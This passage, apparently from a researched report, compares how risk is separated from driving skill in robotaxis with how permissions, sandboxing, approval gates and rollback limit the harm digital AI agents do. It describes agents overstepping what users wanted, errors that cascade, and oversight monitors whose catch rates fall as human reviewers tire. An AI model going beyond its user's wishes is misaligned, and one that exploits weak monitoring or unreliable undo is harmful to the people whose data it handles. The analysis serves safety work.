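Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it together. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But so many requests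 arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars waited at intersections.

GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that another was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

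Waiting for a person to answer is cautious for a single car, but not when hundreds of cars need answers from the same small team. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem. Waymo could employ enough people to cover a blackout, but it would also have to pay them on every ordinary day.

### A simple check beside a complex driver

Engineers cannot easily verify driving software that uses machine learning, because they cannot determine its behaviour by reading its code. A much simpler program running alongside it is easier to verify and can block certain dangerous commands, regardless of how the main software produced them.

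Werling and colleagues give an example from driver assistance. A lane-keeping system that suddenly steered hard could push a car out of its lane even if the driver had both hands firmly on the wheel. A limiter that caps the steering force prevents this without cameras or knowledge of the road. The car can still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver will probably correct that. Engineers then have to show only that such drifts are rare enough, say one in 1,000 hours, which they can do with road tests.

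Werling and colleagues argue that this approach stops working from Level 3 upwards, because the car can no longer rely on a driver to catch the smaller errors. The limiter still prevents violent steering, but it does not stop a car from driving straight into a queue of traffic. Preventing that requires a check that uses the positions and speeds of the other vehicles.

### The safe following distance

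Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules for such a check. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and places with a poor view. The rule for following gives the smallest gap that a car should leave behind the one ahead:

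d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the result is negative).
- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car will apply after the response time.
- B is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

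The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. Before it responds, the rear car travels vt + ½at² and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes no harder than b. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance, u²/2B, because the rear car can use that distance too.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s² and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If it brakes at no less than 6 m/s², the rear car's braking distance falls from 57.8 m to 38.5 m and the required gap falls to about 24 m.

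The choice also affects how many cars fit on the road. The last column below shows this number if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Least braking by the rear car | Required gap | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s | 1,500 |
| 5 m/s² | 32 m | 1.6 s | 1,970 |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s | 2,490 |

About two-thirds more cars can use the lane if the rear car is assumed to brake harder. But the rear car must then brake at 6 m/s² or more whenever the gap becomes unsafe, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

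The assumption about braking may also be wrong. If worn tyres limit the rear car to 4 m/s² when its operator assumed 6, and the front car brakes at 8, the rear car hits it at about 45 km/h. The danger comes from a mismatch in how quickly the cars can stop, so rain, which affects both, matters less than one might expect. If neither could brake harder than 4 m/s², a gap of 18 m would be enough. Other drivers can also cause a mismatch. For example, a front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it.

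### What the check guarantees

If the assumptions hold, and the car brakes as the rule requires once the gap becomes unsafe, it will not run into the car ahead. This follows from the arithmetic whether the main driving software is good or bad, so showing it doesn't require millions of kilometres of crash-free driving. To that extent, the check separates safety from skill. But another driver can still swerve into the car or hit it from behind. The rules aim to keep the car from causing a crash, which is why "responsibility" is in the name.

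The guarantee also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the gap is again 24 m, but the sensors put the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 15, the safe gap is about 35 m and the check approves a gap 11 m too short. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the safe gap is 49 m. If the sensors miss the vehicle, the check cannot measure the gap. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software predicted that the woman would move along the neighbouring lane, and a distance rule that used this prediction would not have detected a danger.

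A car can also lose information it had a moment earlier. In May 2026 a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic at an intersection. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong. The company found that its software did not reliably keep following the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. An independent check with a rule to obey police officers would have failed in the same way if it had relied on the same view of the road.

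A safety check protects against perception errors only if it does not make the same errors. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move, according to CNN. Since both made the same mistake, a second copy of the software would have been a poor check on the first.

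Sensors of different kinds are less likely to make the same mistake than sensors of the same kind. Werling and colleagues give an invented example of a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar that brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one pedestrian and the last misses two. If the misses are independent, the estimated rate of failing to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the system as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row, or roughly 100 times as much data.

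The saving depends on the camera and lidar missing things independently. If fog blinded both at once in one encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often, and 1,000 test encounters would probably not reveal the problem.

If two of a car's three sensors must agree before it brakes, one false detection cannot trigger the brakes. The car makes fewer false stops than it would if any one sensor could apply the brakes, and misses fewer people than it would if all three had to agree. But a safety check with its own sensors and its own way of recognising pedestrians is not separate from the car's capability, because it reduces risk by making the car as a whole better at perceiving the road.

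### Monitors that work during the trip

Ideally, a car would notice when its perception was getting worse and slow down or stop before an error caused harm. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*. Engineers want to know how likely a car is to miss a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but the car cannot count the pedestrians it has failed to see.

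Engineers have to use indirect signs instead. They can run several neural networks on the same scene and measure how much their answers differ, or switch off random parts of one network and see how much its answer changes. They can also track conditions that affect perception, such as the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

The first two methods detect uncertainty, but some of the worst errors may involve none. If every network learned from data with few people pushing bicycles, they may all give the same wrong answer when one appears. Weather and speed are easier to measure without relying on the networks. A car can slow down in heavy rain without identifying which pedestrians it would otherwise have missed. A monitor that tracks these conditions works much like an operating limit that changes during the trip, and like any limit it makes some journeys slower than necessary.

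Waymo's June update also acts on partial evidence, slowing the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The update cannot help if the software detects nothing unusual. Tiền Phong reports that in eight of the later incidents, the cars did not correctly identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

Companies also monitor their cars for faults. Zoox has a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of a vehicle's hardware and software and helps coordinate its backup systems. Schubert and colleagues report that Waymo applies comparable principles, but they know of no public account of how companies choose what to monitor. Without one, outsiders can't easily judge how many faults the monitors would catch.

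Monitors can also check whether a car is reaching the edge of its operational design domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a method for arguing that a vehicle is safe enough, using a car's response to leaving its domain as the example. But designers have to decide beforehand which conditions a monitor checks, and they cannot foresee everything that happens on a public road.

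### How much separation this gives

A broad operating limit separates risk from skill most completely. Waymo's freeway pause removed the dangers of freeway driving from its driverless service within days, and it did not depend on the cars recognising anything. Fallback manoeuvres and independent checks restrict useful driving much less, but they also separate risk from skill less completely, because in a driverless car most of them depend on perception. The main exceptions are very simple ones, such as a cap on steering force or a rule to stay still after any collision, and these either cover few dangers or leave stopped cars in the way.

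Broad limits are also hard to apply on city streets, where robotaxis mostly operate. BMW's traffic-jam system avoids most pedestrians because its customers only want help on the motorway. A taxi has to pick people up where they live and work, so keeping it away from pedestrians would make the service unworkable. City authorities can still exclude robotaxis from particular places or at particular times. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco's mayoral administration now considers robotaxis reliable in normal conditions but not in unusual ones, and uses geofences, or virtual boundaries, to keep them away from large events.

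The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News. Waymo could remove the risk quickly without improving its cars, but it needs more capable cars to restore the service.

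## What crash records show about driving skill and risk

Engineers can verify a steering limiter on its own, but they can't test a whole driverless taxi's safety separately from its driving skill, because the same software that carries passengers through traffic also makes the errors that hurt people. If skill and risk cannot be separated, the natural test is to let the car drive and count the harm per mile. This doesn't require a theory of why crashes happen, but it takes a great many miles because the worst crashes are rare.

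### How many miles are enough

Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, and deaths occurred independently, its chance of driving n miles without one would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). Once that chance falls to 5%, a fleet with no deaths can claim with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. This happens when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so

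n ≈ 3/r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer was 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release.

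NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which implies 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02, which implies 294 million miles, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives an estimate of 1.12, which implies 267 million. The full-year rate is the better guide because the early months tend to be safer. In 2014, for example, the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

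Another problem with the calculation is that it uses deaths, while a trial counts crashes, and one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future corrected Kalra and Paddock's figure for this and got 291 million miles. A larger correction lowers the figure. Many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles, and a fleet's record includes crashes that other drivers caused, so the fair benchmark counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, counted 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles of human driving in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which halves the distance needed.

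Each fatal crash increases the number of miles a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet with no fatal crashes needs about 3/r miles, where r is the human rate of fatal crashes per mile. After one fatal crash it needs about 4.7/r miles, the distance over which human drivers would have only a 5% chance of having one or none.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.10 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
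|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

A fleet that passes this test has shown only that it is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its death rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years to drive that far.

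Large improvements can be detected over fewer miles. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of driving 572 million miles with no more than two deaths, few enough to pass the 1.10 benchmark. The 87% figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates, including Kalra and Paddock's, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

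Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate, and Waymo has driven well over that.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from those figures, with 95% intervals from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

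| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. The count of three may also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

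Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes it counted could have been fatal. Against the 2.2 benchmark, 271 million miles would be enough for a significant result if there were one fatal crash or none, but not if there were two or three.

The reductions vary a great deal by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars had.

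In most of those crashes, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Jang compared the mix of crashes across all driverless operators in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a method that requires no mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two were equally common. This comparison would make driverless cars look better than they should if their abrupt braking caused some of the crashes, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

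This pattern fits the idea that risk has two sources. Better driving has removed most of the crashes that a driver can prevent, but it has done much less to reduce the danger of being on the road among other people's cars.

### Which human drivers, and where

The human crash rate covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and that having a lower rate does not make a fleet "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder benchmark to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

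Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so having newer cars accounts for little of the gap.

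Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. A report from the group Impact NYC found that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller (2026), who writes the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, says this is wrong. There is good reason to doubt the finding, because three serious crashes in 271 million miles are compatible with a true rate from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, a fourteen-fold range. Human crash rates also differ so much between cities that a comparison across them may mostly reflect differences between the cities. Still, Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, so it remains unclear how its cars compare with professional drivers.

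Location affects the results most. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use only police reports and average over the whole urban area.

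Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human benchmark by its own method and 76% below by theirs. Comparing Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with the lower human benchmark would give a 47% reduction. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that would never be reported to the police. Waymo's rate is lower in all three comparisons, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

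Teoh and colleagues' study is the most useful check on Waymo's figures, because the company did not run it. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, with 64 crashes that might have prompted a call to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. By city, the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, based on only two crashes. Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate.

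Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets could explain part of the reduction in injuries, but Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because no one publishes mileage by speed limit.

### Which crashes count

Operators of driverless cars have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, whereas human drivers fail to report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, and without that adjustment its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It does not adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, where the reductions are at least as large, so under-reporting cannot explain the overall result.

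To deal with the problem, Teoh and colleagues read the account of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 159 of 736 crashes, or 22%. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the judgements were sensible but imprecise. The small reduction in San Francisco may partly reflect inconsistencies in this measure, according to Streetsblog (2026).

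Operators write those accounts. Jang found 26 crashes in which data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read only the operators' accounts recognised this in seven of them. People may read more carefully than the model did, but Teoh and colleagues' figures on who hit whom come from the same accounts, so they may miss some of these crashes too. Jang's ratio uses the contact data and still shows a large difference.

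Jang also warns against treating a tow as a sign of a severe crash. Federal records list 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Fleets tow any car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight.

Waymo's headline figures include crashes regardless of who caused them. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

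Empty cars complicate the comparison more, because about half of the Waymos in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. This is a strong reply, since having nobody inside doesn't make a collision less severe. Empty cars also do reduce injuries, unless they add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile.

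### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's total combines miles from every version of its software since the service began, including versions no longer in use. Recent versions account for most of the miles because mileage has grown so quickly. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so almost a fifth of the miles in the current total came in the following three months.

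A quarter with that many miles is long enough to detect some changes but not others. At Waymo's average rates, 50 million miles produce about 34 injury crashes, and an update that doubled the number would be obvious. Serious crashes happen only about once every two quarters at that mileage. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would see roughly one a quarter and could not distinguish the increase from bad luck. A good average can also hide a specific defect. Waymo had to recall its cars several times in 2026 while its overall figures barely moved.

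Crash records are even less informative about other companies. Teoh and colleagues' data include 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been reported to the police, but they could not calculate a comparable rate because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Waymo's results also may not apply to new places. Analysts object that the data come only from urban roads the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

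### Attempts to shorten the wait

BMW's engineers call the mileage problem the "approval trap". Werling and colleagues avoid it by measuring how often each component fails and using simulation to estimate how often the failures combine to hurt someone. As with their three sensors, the reduction in test mileage depends on knowing which failures occur together.

Road testing can be manageable for a single, simple behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448 about emergency brakes that activate for no reason. In the example, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by people. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, a human driver runs into the car ahead about once in 2.3 million miles, so a test car would have to drive about 7 million miles without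 false braking. This requirement is cautious, since most false braking causes no collision. But if the same method were applied to every way a driverless car could hurt someone, no developer could drive the required distances before release.

Scenario tests put the software in situations known to be dangerous. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the test included only crashes that humans had failed to avoid, so it could not reveal mistakes that only software would make, such as discarding a pedestrian's past path each time it reclassifies her.

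Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society. To estimate the average risk from the risks in individual scenarios, engineers must know how often each scenario occurs and whether their list of scenarios is complete.

Simulated traffic can be used to estimate how often a driving system crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of random traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every other road user, so the estimate excludes perception errors.

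It also isn't clear how accurate the estimate is. The direct way to check a simulated crash rate is to compare it with the real rate for the same software. The better the software drives, the more miles this takes, and for a very good driver it takes the same enormous mileage that the simulation was meant to replace. In practice, engineers can check a simulator only against common events, such as hard braking and minor bumps, and must then assume it also simulates rare ones accurately.

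Near misses, such as sudden braking and narrow escapes, are far more common than injuries, so a fleet can record thousands of them quickly. But near misses predict injuries only if the ratio between the two is known, and that ratio may differ between software and human drivers.

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of this kind of reasoning, with minor crashes in place of near misses. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes in general, Waymo would have had about 10. It had three, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. Estimating from the more common crashes would therefore have understated the improvement in serious ones. Another company's cars could show the opposite pattern, with few minor crashes and unusually many severe ones, and nobody would know until the severe crashes happened.

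Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the main proposals for reducing road testing. Several looked promising, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Harm that has to happen first

Counting crashes measures risk only after people have been exposed to it. Waymo's good record includes 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury. If the cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, there would have been about 1,000 such crashes over the same miles. A company can limit the harm by starting with a small fleet, safety drivers and easy streets, but the evidence then comes in more slowly and applies to easier driving.

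The method is weakest for rare disasters. By the rule of three, an event that has not happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once in 90 million. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, that would be about twice a year. The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, which may not be true in a fleet running the same software. Kalra and Paddock mention that autonomous cars could add the danger of cyberattacks. An attack or a faulty update could affect thousands of cars within minutes, much as San Francisco's blackout stranded cars at the same time. Millions of uneventful miles beforehand would be of little help in estimating how many people such an event might hurt.

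## How permissions, isolation and undo change the risk of digital agents

Digital agents are the best evidence for the view that capability and risk can be separated. The owner of a database agent can reduce risk by testing the agent on a copy of the database, requiring approval before it deletes anything, and restoring any records it deletes by mistake. None of these measures makes the agent worse at writing queries. A self-driving taxi company, by contrast, learns how dangerous its cars are partly by driving them among people.

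Permissions, isolation and undo are possible because people built the environment in which the agent acts. An engineer can pause a database, copy it exactly, inspect it and restore it to an earlier state, but can't pause or copy a street.

### Six controls and their physical counterparts

An approval gate is software that holds each risky command until a person accepts or rejects it. A remote worker can similarly confirm a driverless taxi's plan when the car is already stopped at a traffic light that is out, but a moving car cannot wait for an answer. The worker also has to judge the street from camera images, while someone approving a deletion can read the exact command.

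Isolation, or sandboxing, means running an agent in an environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. A coding agent might get a virtual computer with copies of the files and no internet connection, so a mistaken deletion destroys only the copies. A test track for autonomous vehicles similarly protects the public, but its dummies and mock junctions only approximate a street, whereas a copied database can be identical to the original.

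A trial run shows what an action would do before anyone commits to it. For example, an engineer can count the rows a deletion would remove. If a tool offers no preview, developers can imitate the tool. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to block actions that are hard to reverse, describes an earlier system called ToolEmu that emulates an agent's tool calls before release. The imitation may respond differently from the real tool, so its results are less certain. Simulated driving always has this weakness, because simulated pedestrians step out only in ways their programmers allowed for.

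A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, so people have a chance to notice a problem before it spreads. Developers can also make an agent stop after repeated warnings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically blocks risky commands. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and turns to the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These limits do little when a single action can do all the damage, as happened at PocketOS. The nearest equivalents for cars are speed caps and small fleets, which make harm less severe or less frequent on average, but the size of the benefit depends on who is in the road.

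Logs record what an agent did, so engineers can trace and repair the damage. A database log can list every change exactly, but a car's log contains only what its sensors and software registered. For example, the software in the Uber SUV that killed a woman in Tempe never classified her as a pedestrian.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state by restoring a saved copy or reversing each action in turn. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS that saves a checkpoint before each group of actions and keeps a list of what it has done. If the actions made things worse, according to a measure of severity, a separate undo agent reverses them. A car crash can't be rolled back this way, because repairing the car and treating an injured pedestrian don't return either to their state before the impact.

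Physical versions of permissions, isolation and undo still reduce risk, but engineers have to estimate by how much from assumptions about people, sensors and vehicles. In software, the same controls can come close to guarantees if people set them up correctly and keep using them properly.

### One error a day

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the controls could achieve. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which is one error a day. A reviewer catches 90% of the errors before they take effect, and engineers can fully undo 95% of the rest. The number of lasting errors a day is

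L = N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − u) = 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

where N is the number of actions, p is the error rate, c is the share of errors caught and u is the share of the remaining errors that can be undone. The result is one lasting error every 200 days. The agent is no more skilful than before, yet it does lasting damage 200 times less often.

Neither reduction is available for a moving car. If its software makes one dangerous steering error a day, nobody can review the error before it happens or undo a collision it causes. To get the same improvement, its developers would have to make the software itself err 200 times less often.

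The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as careful at the end of the day as at the start, that errors are independent, and that the errors the reviewer misses are as easy to undo as any others. These assumptions often fail in practice.

### When reviewers tire

At 30 seconds each, 1,000 reviews would take more than eight hours. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who works reliably up to a certain number of reviews and then deteriorates. The chance of catching an error at the nth review is

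r(n) = max(m, 1 − s × max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the loss of reliability with each further review and m is the lowest level it reaches. Turan sets s at 0.02 and m at 0.2, and tries several capacities. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything up to the 50th review but only one error in five from the 90th onwards. Over 1,000 reviews, this averages about 26%.

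These values are assumed, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar measurement from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a second AI model, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

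The table puts these catch rates into the example and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Who or what checks the actions | Errors caught | Lasting errors a day | One lasting error every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the original example | 90% | 0.005 | 200 days |
| Tiring reviewer, Turan's model | 26% | 0.037 | 27 days |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 0.043 | 23 days |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.048 | 21 days |
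| Anthropic's automatic check | 89% | 0.0055 | 182 days |

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also promoting the feature that did better. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check did worse, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even at 30%, the check would catch far more than the testers did.

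The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. A quick filter screens each action, and a slower analysis reviews the ones it flags. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower analysis cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off similar to the one in emergency braking. A false block is much less serious than false braking because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

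Reviewers can also catch more errors when they check fewer actions. Suppose a filter sends Turan's reviewer only the 50 riskiest actions of the day, and these include 80% of the errors (another invented figure). The reviewer then catches 80% of all errors instead of 26%, while doing one-twentieth of the work. A company could instead split the 1,000 reviews among 20 fresh reviewers, but it might then spend more on checking the agent than the agent saves.

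Better displays have helped people oversee agents less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

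Companies may not notice that their reviewers have stopped paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. A company can detect it by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. This would let the company measure c instead of guessing it. The same paper recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved.

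### When errors cluster

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several ways in which agents' errors compound. These include contamination, where an agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, and cascades, where one error affects several later steps. For example, an agent that mistakes a live customer table for test data may get every later step involving that table wrong.

Suppose each error missed in review leads to nine more before anyone notices. In the example, uncorrected errors then rise from 0.1 to 1 a day, and lasting errors from 0.005 to 0.05 a day, even if each error is as easy to undo as before.

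Clustering can also make the worst day much worse without changing the average. An agent that makes 100 errors together every 100 days still averages one a day. But if the reviewer accepts or rejects the whole batch, and engineers can undo either all of it or none, a lasting failure destroys 100 records. This would happen about once in 55 years for a single agent, but about 18 times a year across 1,000 companies running similar agents.

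The biggest problem with the calculation is that approval and undo may fail for the same reason. A person who does not realise that a command will delete the backups is likely to approve it, and the deletion then makes recovery harder. If half of the errors that escape review could not be undone, instead of one in 20, the example would have ten times as many lasting errors. At PocketOS, a backup in a separate account that the agent's token could not reach would have prevented a failure of approval from also causing a failure of undo.

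### What it takes to undo an action

Permission to use a tool does not show whether anyone can reverse a mistake made with it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

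Restoring even a complete backup can cause new damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the experimenters restored the saved copy. This recovered the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a simple comparison would not have revealed the loss.

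*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the reversible share of a task as a fixed property of its tools, which developers can know before the agent starts. This is useful for planning, but Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that the share can fall while the agent works, because more legitimate work builds on an error the longer it goes unnoticed.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes. About 62% were classed as only reading information, and 21.5% fell into the least reversible class, which includes any tool that intentionally sends content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft label for only 75 and placed 67 in a less reversible class. The share of tools whose effects are hard to reverse may therefore be higher than the draft labels indicate.

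### Five roles for the user of one agent

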